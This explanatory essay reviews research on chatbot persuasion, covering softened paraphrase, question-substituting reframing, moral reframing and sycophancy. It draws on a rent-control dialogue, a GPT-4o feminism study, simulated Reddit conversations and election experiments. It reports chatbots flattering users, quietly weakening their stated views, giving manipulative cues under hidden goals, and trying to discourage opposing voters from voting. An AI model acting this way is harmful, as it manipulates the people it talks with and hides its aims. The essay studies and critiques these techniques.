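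The 69 people who received altered forms explained about three of the altered answers each, and corrected only 12 percent of these. One man had placed his mark for experience 94 percent of the way towards Clinton. When he saw it at 59 percent, he explained that both candidates were experienced in their own fields. The experimenter then totalled the answers and told nearly everyone that most of their answers were "open-minded", and 94 percent justified this score. In an online version, 498 Americans corrected 41 percent of the altered answers, and a little over 70 percent of both Clinton's and Trump's supporters justified the moderate views attributed to them.

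Yet participants' overall judgments of the candidates did not detectably change in either experiment. Even after explaining why they were moderate, they rated their own candidate about as highly as the control group did. Strandberg and colleagues did not ask them to rate the individual traits again, so the milder trait ratings might have lasted. People may also have accepted the milder answers more readily because "open-minded" is a compliment. The researchers suspect that people would have reacted differently to being called "wishy-washy".

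Studies also disagree about the effect on voting intentions. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, reversed Swedish voters' answers on election issues and found that their voting intentions shifted. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no such shift in Argentina. Their participants were less confident in altered answers than in genuine ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration.

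### How a paraphrase differs from an altered answer

People in both situations can correct the mistake (the Swedish participants had a button for it), but the mistake looks different in each. A participant who sees a mark in what looks like their own handwriting has two obvious explanations, that it is their real opinion or that they made an error. The tenant could also think that the chatbot misunderstood, and their own message is still on the screen, a line above the paraphrase.

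The American results suggest this may matter. Participants corrected far more answers online than on paper, and Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people find it easy to blame a computer for losing their answers. But the online participants also didn't have to explain their answers aloud, and they checked them closer to the election.

The choice-blindness experiments also asked people to read out or explain the false answer, whereas the tenant just says "I guess so, yes" and moves on. Softening a view should therefore have a smaller effect than reversing a survey answer, and it may have none. None of these experiments compared a softened paraphrase with a faithful one in otherwise identical conversations, which would be needed to measure the effect.

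### The case for accurate restatement

There is better evidence that openly acknowledging an opposing view helps. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) built an algorithm to recognise language that signals willingness to engage with opposing views. Government executives who used more of this language in policy discussions seemed better teammates and advisers to the people who disagreed with them, and Wikipedia editors who used more of it attracted fewer personal attacks. Those are associations, but the researchers also taught writers a "receptiveness recipe", and readers judged the resulting messages more persuasive.

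In *Beyond persuasion*, Minson, Hagmann and Luo (2023) trained supporters of COVID-19 vaccines to show receptiveness to people who were hesitant about them. The trained supporters were as persuasive as others told only to be as persuasive as possible, and the hesitant people found them more reasonable and trustworthy. This suggests that a persuader can acknowledge the other side without becoming less persuasive, although people can find a message persuasive without changing their minds.

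Receptive language can also spread to the other party. In *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues had 729 Americans reply to a political opponent's statement, about half of them after training in receptive language. Another 2,328 people then answered these replies. Those who answered a trained writer used more receptive language themselves, but the increase was about a seventh of what the training had produced in the writers.

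The algorithm used in this research gives a lot of weight to phrases such as "I understand" and "I agree", but it doesn't check whether the restatement that follows is accurate. A softened restatement such as "I understand that you'd like some limits in certain cases" could score as well as a faithful one. People following the recipe are meant to show that they have understood the other position by restating it, which requires accuracy, but the experiments did not test accuracy separately.

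### Hard cases

Mediators often soften what someone said when they summarize it, with good reason. Suppose a tenant tells a mediator, "My landlord is a greedy crook, and he has to put the rent back to what it was." The mediator might tell the landlord that the tenant is angry and wants the old rent restored. This drops the insult but keeps the demand. If the mediator instead said that the tenant "would appreciate some flexibility", the landlord would gain a concession that the tenant never made.

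A paraphrase that corrects an overstatement is harder to judge. The tenant said that nothing else would keep families in the city, but they might readily admit that new homes would help in ten years. The chatbot could ask, "Do you mean that nothing else would work soon enough?" This is weaker than what the tenant said but may be closer to what they believe, and they can say whether it is. If the chatbot has evidence that the tenant's claim is wrong, it can also raise that as its own objection. If it quietly replaces "nothing else will" with "might help", the tenant has no question to answer or objection to dispute.

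Asking someone to confirm a restatement is good practice, but it doesn't ensure that a correction will be accepted. The online essay *Basics of Handling Disagreements with People* advises readers to rephrase what the other person said and invite correction. A commenter objected that careless rephrasing can amount to lying about what someone has said, and that many people stick to their version even after being told it is wrong. A chatbot's reply to a correction is therefore more revealing than its invitation to make one. If a tenant says "every apartment" and the chatbot goes on discussing "certain cases", it has ignored the correction.

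The tenant may also have said "I guess so, yes" only to be polite. Someone reading the transcript could take this for a change of mind, though the tenant might afterwards privately rate their support for caps as high as before. Even then, the chatbot's next question starts from "some limits", and a tenant who wants to return to caps on every apartment must first take back something they agreed to.

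## Reframing the question

In the third turn of the rent-control dialogue, the chatbot suggests that "maybe the real issue isn't caps at all" and asks the tenant how to get more homes built. This is reframing, or changing the terms in which someone considers an issue. Reframing isn't dishonest in itself. If someone is agonising over a job offer in another city, a friend who asks whether they want to live there at all is reframing the decision, and is probably helping them.

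### Four ways to reframe an issue

| Form | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence framing | The wording, while the facts stay the same | "Caps would take 5 percent of rented homes off the market" becomes "Caps would leave 95 percent on the market" |
| Emphasis framing | The consideration that gets the most attention | The chatbot talks about repairs that owners might put off, rather than families who might leave |
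| Moral reframing | The value behind the argument | The chatbot tells a tenant who values community that caps make it harder for neighbours' grown-up children to find a home nearby |
| Question substitution | The question itself | "Should the city cap rents?" becomes "How can the city get more homes built?" |

The tenant is still deciding whether the city should cap rents after the first three kinds of reframing, but a question substitution gives them a different question to decide.

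Pivoting also changes the subject, but to avoid an argument. The chatbot pivots if the tenant says that landlords charge whatever the law allows and it responds by asking whether their own landlord has protected their deposit. The question is still about landlords, but it offers no new way to think about caps. A persuader can reframe an issue without avoiding the person's argument by answering it first.

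A presupposing question, such as "Why do rent caps always end up hurting tenants?", contains a claim that the person can reject only by refusing to answer the question as asked. An open question, such as "Do rent caps hurt tenants?", raises the same subject but lets the person say no.

### The same facts in different words

The best-known demonstration of equivalence framing is a problem about a disease. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a program with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72 percent chose the first program.

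Another 155 students read the same story, but with the programs described by how many people would die. Under one program, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the certain outcome, although it was the same as before, since 400 die if 200 of the 600 survive.

The certain option and the gamble also save the same number of people on average, because a third of 600 is 200. The choice between them therefore depends on how people feel about risk. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and each additional gain or loss matters less than the one before. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of saving 600 is less attractive than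 saving 200 for certain. Likewise, 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths seems less bad than 400 certain deaths. The theory also holds that people don't weigh probabilities in proportion, but the diminishing effect of gains and losses is enough to produce the reversal.

Some readers may not see the two versions as equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and someone could take it to mean that at least 200 will survive. Political conversations also rarely offer a clear choice between a certainty and a gamble, so rewording a sentence about rent control is unlikely to move support from 72 percent to 22 percent.

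### Stressing a different consideration

Most political framing is emphasis framing. A simple model of how it works treats an attitude as a weighted sum:

attitude = (w₁ × v₁) + (w₂ × v₂) + …

Each v is how good or bad a consideration makes the policy look, and each w is the weight the person gives that consideration. Suppose the tenant scores caps at +8 for keeping families in the city and −4 for discouraging new building. If keeping families gets three-quarters of the weight, the total is 6 − 1 = 5, and the tenant supports caps. If the chatbot talks about new building until that consideration gets three-quarters of the weight, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the tenant opposes caps without having changed their mind about what caps would do.

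This change isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who prefers the certain option in one version of the disease problem and the gamble in the other is inconsistent, but a tenant who thinks harder about building may be giving it the weight it deserves. An observer can't tell from the change in attitude alone whether it is a mistake.

Emphasis framing works less well when people hear from both sides. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) gave people arguments about a proposal to limit urban growth. Some people read that it would preserve open space, some that it would raise housing costs, and some read both. A strong argument changed opinions when people read it alone, but two strong arguments on opposite sides largely cancelled out. When people read a strong argument on one side and a weak one on the other, the strong one usually had more influence,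 and the weak one could even move people away from the position it supported.

In ordinary politics, a tenant who hears a landlords' association discuss rent caps in terms of building may soon hear a tenants' union discuss them in terms of evictions. In a conversation with a chatbot that has been told to oppose caps, the other side comes up only if the tenant raises it. If the tenant asks the chatbot for that side, the system prompt may affect how well the chatbot presents it.

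A persuader can also stress whatever the listener already cares about most, which a chatbot can easily find out by asking. In *Issue-Based Microtargeting*, Velez and Liu used language models to create audio advertisements for candidates in a hypothetical election. Advertisements about an issue the listener had named as important raised support by over 10 percentage points more than the generic advertisement that had performed best in earlier tests. Tailoring to demographics or personality had mixed effects. People probably have weaker opinions about invented candidates than about their own rent, so the 10-point figure may not hold in a conversation about housing.

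### Appealing to the listener's values

Moral reframing is a kind of emphasis framing that appeals to values the listener already holds. In *Moral reframing*, Feinberg and Willer (2019) attribute part of the hostility between American liberals and conservatives to a "moral empathy gap", in which each side fails to understand the other's moral concerns. The theory draws on research suggesting that liberals care most about harm and fairness, while conservatives also give considerable weight to loyalty, authority and purity.

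Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, tested the idea on several issues. In one experiment, conservatives read a passage in favour of same-sex marriage. One version appealed to fairness and equality, and another described same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans. Stanford News (2015) reports that the fairness version persuaded conservatives significantly less. The method also worked on liberals, who were more willing to support high military spending when they read that the armed forces help disadvantaged people achieve equality.

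Both passages in such an experiment argue for the same policy, so the comparison is much better than one between an argument and no argument. But the passages still differ in more than the value they appeal to. Describing gay couples as patriotic may change how a conservative reader sees those couples, as well as how well the policy seems to fit the reader's values.

People rarely use moral reframing unless prompted. Willer told Stanford News that people asked to make a moral argument tend to make the one they believe in. GPT-4o's tendency to appeal to fairness in Crabtree and colleagues' conversations looks similar.

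Later experiments are encouraging but don't settle how well the method works. *Moral Reframing Increases Support for Economically Progressive Candidates* (Mernyk, Voelkel and Willer, 2022) reports two experiments with 4,138 participants in total, one of them on a national probability sample. A presidential candidate with a progressive economic platform won more support when he presented it in terms of values such as patriotism and family than when he talked about equality and social justice. *Inter‐attitude centrality does not appear to reduce persuasion for political attitudes* (Brandt and Vallabha, 2023) reports three experiments that used moral reframing to test whether an attitude is harder to change when it is closely connected to a person's other attitudes. They found no sign that it is. The moral-reframing instruction in the *Levers* experiments had a weak result, which is less encouraging.

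The theory behind moral reframing is also in some doubt. *The Argument and Some Objections* discusses earlier work in which Feinberg and Willer used differences in moral values to explain political conflict over climate change. It points out that if the evidence for those differences is weak, and the argument from them to moral reframing is flawed, it's puzzling that moral reframing seems to work at all. It may work because a reframed argument is often less familiar. A conservative who has heard the fairness case for same-sex marriage many times may have a reply ready for it, but not for the patriotic case. If so, moral reframing would be less useful once everybody did it.

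### Answering the person's own reason

A persuader can find out what a person's attitude is based on and argue against that, instead of introducing a new consideration. Velez, Liu and Clifford (2026) tested this approach in *Beyond Belief Change* (*American Political Science Review*) because political information often changes what people believe without changing what they support. They suggest this happens because the information usually concerns beliefs that don't matter much to the person's attitude.

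The experiments worked like this:

1. A language model interviewed each participant about a political issue they cared deeply about, and identified a "focal belief" that the participant used to justify their position.
2. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read a counterargument to the focal belief, a counterargument to a "distal belief", or a placebo. A distal belief is relevant to the issue, but the participant had not mentioned it.
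3. The researchers measured both beliefs and attitudes, and followed participants up after ten days.

Both kinds of counterargument weakened the belief they targeted, and the beliefs were still weaker ten days later. But Velez, Liu and Clifford found that arguing against the focal belief changed attitudes more, and for longer.

The tenant's focal belief might be that landlords charge whatever the law lets them charge. A distal belief might be that rent caps don't discourage repairs. The tenant could accept evidence that caps do discourage repairs and still want caps, because repairs were never the reason for wanting them. Evidence that competition keeps rents down where many homes are empty would be harder to dismiss.

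The experiments used two large online convenience samples. They leave some uncertainty about why the focal arguments worked better, because a counterargument to the focal belief also replies to something the participant has just said. People may have read it more carefully for that reason, even if the belief was no more important than others.

Answering a focal belief is not reframing in the sense used here, because the question stays the same and the persuader chooses which belief to discuss based on what the person says matters. If anything, the results suggest that a persuader who leaves the tenant's reason unanswered gives up some influence. They don't show this directly, because the distal arguments still concerned the original issue and no group was asked a substitute question.

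The reason someone gives may not be the reason they hold the view. In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall assumes that people keep their political beliefs largely for personal reasons that have little to do with evidence, and argues that a persuader who ignores those reasons is being insensitive. The tenant may want caps mainly because they are frightened of having to leave. A good answer to their claim about landlords could then miss their main concern, and it might be better to ask what would make them feel secure.

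A polite chatbot can probably challenge someone's main reason for a deeply held position without making them more extreme. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) used GPT-3, an earlier language model, to write counterarguments to such positions. They found that people moved further from the argument only when it was contentious and vitriolic.

### Which new question bears on rent control?

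One way to judge a new question is by whether its answer could change the answer to the old one. Suppose the chatbot had said, "You want families to be able to stay. If a cap led to fewer new apartments, would you still support it?" This reframes the conversation by introducing supply into a discussion of rents, but the answer bears directly on caps. If the tenant thinks a cap would reduce building so much that families couldn't find homes, they have a reason to reconsider. If they think it wouldn't, or that protecting current tenants matters more, they can still reasonably support the cap.

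The chatbot asked, "What do you think would get more of them built?" The tenant could answer "faster permits" and be right without learning anything about whether to cap rents. The city could do both, but by saying that the real issue isn't caps "at all", the chatbot made the two policies look like alternatives without giving a reason to think they are.

Besides substituting a question, the chatbot's message presupposes that the city has too few homes, which may be true but which the tenant never said. The chatbot also pivots, because it never answers the tenant's argument about what landlords charge. The word "then" presents the new question as a consequence of the milder view that the tenant has just accepted.

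Building is relevant here, though, because new homes are an obvious counterexample to the tenant's claim that nothing else would keep families in the city. The chatbot could fairly have asked, "Could new homes keep families here as well?" A convincing yes would weaken the case for caps. Both versions are about building, but only this one lets the conversation return to the original question.

### A journalist's conversation with ChatGPT

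In July 2026, the technology journalist Becca Caddy described a conversation that contains both kinds of question in the TechRadar article *I asked ChatGPT to change my mind about something I strongly believed*. She asked ChatGPT to convince her that people should outsource more decisions to AI. After some predictable arguments, it asked her whether the purpose of making decisions is to get the best outcomes or to develop the person who makes them. This new question was fair because it exposed an assumption in the original debate, and ChatGPT acknowledged that the second answer would count against the position it was defending.

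Later, Caddy objected that companies with commercial interests build and control these systems. ChatGPT replied that human advisers have incentives too, and that what matters is whether users can see and understand them. It then told her that "the most interesting version" of her objection was that people experience AI as though it were acting in their interests. That worry is reasonable and overlaps with hers, but it is about what users perceive, whereas her objection was about who controls the systems. Informing users better would ease the problem ChatGPT described without reducing the companies' power.

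Caddy liked feeling understood, then wondered whether it was "just sneaky persuasion". She had asked to be persuaded and was watching for it, and she didn't change her mind. Her account is a useful example of reframing in a real conversation, but we can't infer from it how often reframing works.

### The objection that every discussion has a frame

People's questions already have a frame, so a chatbot that never reframed them would favour whichever frame came first. For example, "Should the city cap rents?" implies that high rents are a problem for the law to fix, and directs attention to people who already have apartments more than to those still looking for one.

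Sometimes people can't make progress without changing the question. In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia argue that reasonable people who see the same evidence can move further apart if they start with different background assumptions. Suppose a report shows that thousands of apartments are empty. Someone who thinks landlords hold apartments back to raise rents will see a reason for stricter rules, while someone who thinks existing rules make renting them out unprofitable will see a reason to relax them. More such reports won't help until the two discuss why the apartments are empty. Freeborn and colleagues find support for this in 3,051 debates from r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions.

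A better standard is whether the user can see the change and refuse it. The chatbot could say, "I'd like to talk about building, because I think it affects whether a cap would help. We can stay with caps if you prefer." The tenant then knows why the chatbot is raising a new question and can decide whether it's worth answering.

Another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems shows why visibility can help. They asked 150 people to make two choices about money, one involving gains and the other losses. Of these people, 73 percent picked a combination that was $10 worse than another with the same chances of winning and losing, and only 3 percent picked the better one. When they added up the amounts and showed the two combinations to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one. Laying out the options seldom makes the answer to a political question obvious, but it's still easier to compare two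 frames when both are in view.

The tenant can see the new question without knowing why the chatbot asked it. An ordinary assistant might raise housing supply because it is relevant, and a chatbot instructed to lower support for caps might raise it in the same words. In either case the tenant can insist on returning to caps, but can't see the system prompt, which is where the two chatbots differ.

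## How often chatbots make these moves in recorded conversations

The most detailed evidence comes from conversations about feminism that Frantzi and colleagues recorded, nearly all of which contained validation and reframing. But the researchers defined reframing broadly. They also had no label for softened restatement, so nobody knows how often the model used it.

### Ten minutes on feminism

The researchers recruited 616 adults in the UK, with quotas for sex and party. Each participant rated feminism on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Then 452 talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, and the other 164 formed the control group.

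Every system prompt told the model to keep its replies short and "try to keep the conversation going". Two versions also gave it a stance to maintain, and a third did not. The voice software used its default cheerful, positive tone. These choices probably made the model friendlier, so validation may be less common without them.

When the model was assigned the view that feminism had not gone far enough, people moved 0.96 points towards that view relative to the control group. When it was assigned the view that feminism had gone too far, they moved 0.38 points the other way. When it had no assigned view, people still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The largest shift is about a tenth of the scale's length, or roughly 0.36 standard deviations.

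These estimates are for someone who started at the midpoint. In the "not far enough" version, the model moved people who disagreed with it further than people who already agreed. Someone who started at 8 would have moved about 1.7 points, and someone who started at 2 only about 0.2. A person at 2 has less room to move, but the pattern held when the researchers left out people with extreme opinions.

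Much of the 0.38-point shift came from movement in the control group. People who heard that feminism had gone too far moved only 0.18 points towards that view. People in the control group, who only recorded their opinions, moved 0.22 points in the opposite direction.

### Labelling the transcripts

The coding scheme covers six techniques. Validation, hedging, pivoting and reframing have roughly the meanings used so far. "Evidence" means any fact, statistic or example that the user hadn't mentioned, and "questions" means only questions that presuppose a claim. The researchers also recorded whether each technique mainly strengthened or weakened the user's point, and whether the model engaged with the reasons the user first gave.

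They did the labelling in stages:

1. One researcher labelled 57 transcripts by hand.
2. The team used 38 of these to refine a set of instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from a different company than GPT-4o.
3. They compared Gemini's labels with the researcher's on the remaining 19, which produced the 92 percent agreement mentioned earlier.
4. A second researcher labelled the same 19 transcripts and agreed with Gemini 90 percent of the time.
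5. Gemini then labelled the whole collection.

This is a reasonable procedure, but 19 transcripts is a small sample, and agreement is easy to reach on a technique that is almost always present. Gemini and both researchers found reframing in all 19. Gemini also found validation in all 19, and the first researcher found it in 18. A program that always answered "yes" would have given the same labels as Gemini for these two techniques. Cohen's kappa, a statistic often used to correct for chance agreement, can't be calculated for reframing here because the labels never varied.

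The test is more informative about hedging, which the first researcher found in 14 transcripts. Gemini agreed with the first researcher about hedging in 17 of the 19 cases. It did worse on pivoting, finding only one of the three cases the first researcher had marked, though the second researcher also marked only one.

The definition of reframing is also very broad. Gemini's instructions were to look for moments when the model turned informal or personal language into a more formal or political concept. If someone complained that women still do all the housework, and the model called this "the unequal division of domestic labour", Gemini could count it as reframing. That is a much smaller change than telling a tenant that the real issue isn't rent caps. The first researcher judged that reframing mainly strengthened the user's point in 13 of the 19 test transcripts and weakened it in the other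 6.

The lack of a label for softened restatement is a larger gap. The hedging label doesn't cover it, because that label applies only to the model's own points. Some softened restatements were probably labeled as reframing that weakened the user's point, but the researchers didn't separate them from the rest.

### A weaker case for one side

The model's behaviour depended heavily on which stance it had to defend. The table shows the percentage of conversations that included each kind of behaviour.

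| | No stance | "Not far enough" | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| Reframing | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Evidence | 73 | 98 | 88 |
| Hedging | 56 | 66 | 89 |
| Pivoting | 27 | 21 | 55 |
| Engagement with the user's first reasons | 74 | 85 | 52 |

When the model argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it nearly always gave evidence, and it engaged with the reasons of 83 percent of the users who disagreed. When it argued the opposite, it engaged with the reasons of 25 percent of those who disagreed, as noted earlier, and it hedged, pivoted and asked presupposing questions more often. If a user had then explained why women still needed feminism, the model would probably have praised the point and changed the subject.

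Frantzi and colleagues suggest that the model argued less well for a position that went against the leaning it acquired in training. The shift in the group with no assigned stance supports this. The researchers also acknowledge that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far. The prompt may have contributed too, since it required the model to maintain its stance only "if tenable", which allowed it to concede when a user made a good point.

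The version that pivoted most was also the less persuasive of the two with a stance. This doesn't show that pivoting is ineffective, because the two versions also made different arguments. The model may have pivoted because it had no good answer, in which case answering directly might have persuaded even fewer people.

### Feeling persuaded and being persuaded

The researchers also used Gemini to label each conversation as sycophantic if it had at least two signs from a list that included five or more instances of validation, frequent pivoting, and challenges that the model hedged or dropped when the user resisted. A model could therefore count as sycophantic while arguing against the user. Gemini applied the label to 98 percent of conversations with no assigned stance and about 87 percent of the others.

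Sycophancy was associated with how people felt about the conversation, but not with opinion change. On 11-point scales, people whose conversations were sycophantic rated the model's arguments 2.65 points closer to their own beliefs, their feelings afterward 1.90 points more positive, and the conversation 1.70 points more persuasive.

People's ratings of persuasiveness were also similar whichever stance the model took, although one stance changed their views more than twice as much as the other. Only 18 percent said the AI had opposed their view, while 63 percent said it had supported it. The "poker face" in the paper's title refers to this combination of a steady, friendly manner and arguments of varying quality.

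So a person's own impression is a poor measure of whether a chatbot has changed their mind. Someone who hears a chatbot praise and elaborate on their existing opinion may call the conversation persuasive even though their opinion hasn't changed. Someone else's opinion may shift by a point or two, yet they may remember only a pleasant chat in which the AI seemed to agree. A company that asked its users how persuasive its chatbot was could easily misjudge both cases.

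Sycophancy may not have caused the good impressions, since an agreeable user may both draw more praise from the model and give higher ratings. The evidence that people can't accurately report how much they were persuaded is stronger, because the researchers assigned the stances at random and measured opinions before and after.

### Forty conversations without sycophancy

Few conversations lacked the most common techniques, so there is little to compare those techniques with. Based on the reported percentages, only about 9 of the 452 conversations lacked reframing and about 13 lacked validation. If people in those nine conversations changed their minds less, the reason could be the missing reframing, but it could equally be that they said very little or had a bad connection.

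Sycophancy was absent from about 40 conversations, which is better but still few. Its estimated association with opinion change was −0.05 points (standard error 0.25, 95 percent confidence interval about −0.54 to 0.44). The data are therefore compatible with no effect, or with one as large as the whole shift that the "too far" version produced.

This estimate also appears to measure movement along the scale from "not far enough" to "too far", rather than movement towards the model's stance. If flattery helped the model whichever side it argued, it would have pushed people down the scale in one group and up it in the other, and the two effects would have partly cancelled out. The result is therefore good evidence against a large effect in one direction along the scale, but weaker evidence that flattery never helps a persuader.

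The same scarcity affects the finding that techniques occurred together. In the "not far enough" group, evidence and reframing had a correlation of 0.66, which Frantzi and colleagues interpret as a sign of integrated argument. But only about three of those 151 conversations lacked evidence, and about three lacked reframing. The correlation would be 0.66 if just two conversations lacked both, and it would be risky to infer a style of argument from two conversations.

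Counting how often a technique appears in each conversation would help, since one compliment in ten minutes is different from twelve.

### Experiments that vary sycophancy

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, avoided these problems by assigning sycophancy at random in an experiment with 1,500 people. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or whether to support a public policy. For each one, they first said which way they were leaning, then decided without help, after chatting with an ordinary AI model, or after chatting with one whose instructions made it more sycophantic.

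The ordinary model was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. It still brought people with opposing leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. People converged less with the more sycophantic model, but they didn't end up further apart than they would have without any chat.

This is evidence that sycophancy can affect decisions, mainly by making a model less useful for correcting users' mistakes. Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for signs that flattery makes people more willing to accept critical information, which is the effect a chatbot would rely on when it opens with validation. They found none. Their participants liked the more sycophantic model slightly less, which seems to conflict with the feminism study. One possible explanation is that people enjoy moderate agreement but find too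 much of it tiresome.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The researchers attribute this to the one-sided facts the chatbots presented, and people's enjoyment to validation. Participants also regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. These results fit the gap in the feminism conversations between how people felt and how much their views moved. They also suggest that the word "sycophancy" causes confusion because it covers both flattery and one-sided information, and a chatbot can do either without the other.

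It is unclear how far the feminism results apply to current chatbots. Frantzi and colleagues tested only one model, since retired by OpenAI, which they chose partly because earlier research had found it especially sycophantic. They also covered only one topic, on which people may feel some pressure to give progressive answers, and measured opinions only once after the conversation. A newer model might validate users less or argue more evenly for both sides.

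### Simulated conversations with five models

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) covered more models and topics, but without human users. They studied how often models use persuasive techniques when people ask them for information or advice. They took 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, on mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations of complicated things, and turned each into a one-sentence question.

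A language model then played the user. It followed one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts, and continued until it had the information it needed. The chatbot was one of five models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 or Qwen3. There were two versions of the chatbot's instructions, one of which told it to be persuasive, and 6,000 conversations in all.

Even without the persuasive instructions, 7,654 of 7,657 model turns contained at least one persuasive technique from a list of 40. The most common was "logical appeal", in 68.9 percent of turns, followed by "framing", in 34.3 percent.

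The figure for framing is much lower than the 98 percent for reframing in the feminism conversations, but the two aren't directly comparable because the first counts turns and the second counts whole conversations. A model that reframes something in one reply out of three has about a 96 percent chance of doing so at least once in eight replies, assuming each reply is independent of the others. The definitions also differ. One of the examples of framing that the researchers gave their labelling model is a reply telling a worried smoker the "good news" that quitting can reduce the risk.

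The moves models made depended heavily on the topic. Models offered encouragement in 53 percent of turns about mental health, compared with 20 percent overall. The user's style mattered less, although models gave more compliments to users who shared personal stories. Claude Sonnet 4 relied more than the other models on logic and evidence, GPT-5 on framing, and Qwen3 on positive emotion and affirmation.

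For comparison, Poungpeth and colleagues labelled 372 of the most popular human replies to the original Reddit posts. Only 63.4 percent contained a persuasive technique, 22.6 percent contained a logical appeal, and about 5 percent contained framing. People used negative emotion and personal experience more often than the models did, and occasionally used threats, which the models never did.

The chatbot replies and Reddit comments had different purposes. A popular Reddit comment may be a joke or a single angry sentence, while chatbots tend to write long, organised answers, which have more room for persuasive techniques. The researchers also used different settings to label the two sets. The comparison shows that chatbots write differently from people on Reddit, but not that they try harder to persuade.

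### Persuasion or explanation?

A technique found in 99.96 percent of turns can't be used to distinguish persuasive replies from ordinary ones. The label "logical appeal", for example, is defined so broadly that almost any competent explanation counts as persuasion. Under the labelling instructions, it applies to a reply explaining that nicotine patches supply a lower dose without the harmful chemicals in cigarettes, so the body can adjust gradually, because the reply sets out reasons step by step.

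The results by topic also suggest that the label does not mainly measure attempts to change people's minds. If it did, one would expect political questions to have the highest rate, but logical appeals appeared in 76 percent of turns on those questions, compared with 82 percent on questions from the forum for simple explanations.

The labels are also rather uncertain. The researchers tested their labelling model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 53 replies that two experts had labelled. Only about 58 percent of the model's labels matched a label from either expert. It usually found at least one technique that an expert also found, so the near-universal total is more reliable than the figure for any single technique.

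A broad definition is still defensible because explanations can change minds. A tenant who asks how rent control works and gets a clear explanation of how it may discourage building could come away less supportive of the policy, even if the chatbot wasn't instructed to oppose it. Users may not think to question what the chatbot chose to explain. But Poungpeth and colleagues did not measure anyone's attitudes, and they accept that identifying a technique doesn't show that a message is persuasive.

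Narrower definitions give much lower rates. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, looked for eight specific cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency, in real conversations about public policy. When the model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, 8.8 percent of its replies contained at least one cue. With instructions to use such cues, the figure rose to 30.3 percent. Yet the two versions did not differ detectably in how often they changed people's views on policy, so counting even these more troubling techniques is a poor way to measure persuasion.

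In the same experiment, the rates were 22.3 and 64.5 percent when a language model played the human side, more than twice as high as with real people. The rates in the simulated Reddit conversations could therefore be too high as well, though nobody has repeated those conversations with real users.

When the model in the simulated conversations was instructed to persuade, framing rose from 34 to about 53 percent of turns, while logical appeals rose only from about 69 to 77 percent. Questions and remarks that encouraged users to reflect fell from about 21 percent to under 4 percent. The persuasive prompt also cast the model as an expert in simplifying complex information, which may account for some of the change. Still, heavy framing and few questions about what the user thinks seem to be better signs that a chatbot is trying to persuade than giving reasons is.

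## How far one conversation moves political attitudes

In the largest recent experiments, chatbots instructed to persuade mostly moved average attitudes by 2 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. The smallest shifts came before the 2024 US presidential election, when most voters already knew a lot about at least one of the candidates.

### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots talk with voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The study's *Peer Review File* (2025), which contains the referees' comments and the researchers' replies, describes the American experiment in detail:

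1. In August and September 2024, 2,306 Americans rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump).
2. They named either the policy issue or the personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them, depending on the group they were in.
3. They exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of the two candidates, chosen at random.
4. They rated the candidates again.

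The chatbot's instructions were to be respectful and fact-based, and to begin by gently acknowledging the person's views, much as the rent-control chatbot does. It also had information on which candidate the person preferred.

Accounts differ on what participants knew. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. But the methods text in the *Peer Review File* says the researchers told them that the AI was neutral and non-judgmental. People may be less guarded with an assistant they think is neutral.

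Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot moved more than two points towards him. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than those about character.

The American chatbots also had to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting. Lin and colleagues found that supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2 to 3 points higher after the encouragement. The discouragement had no detectable effect.

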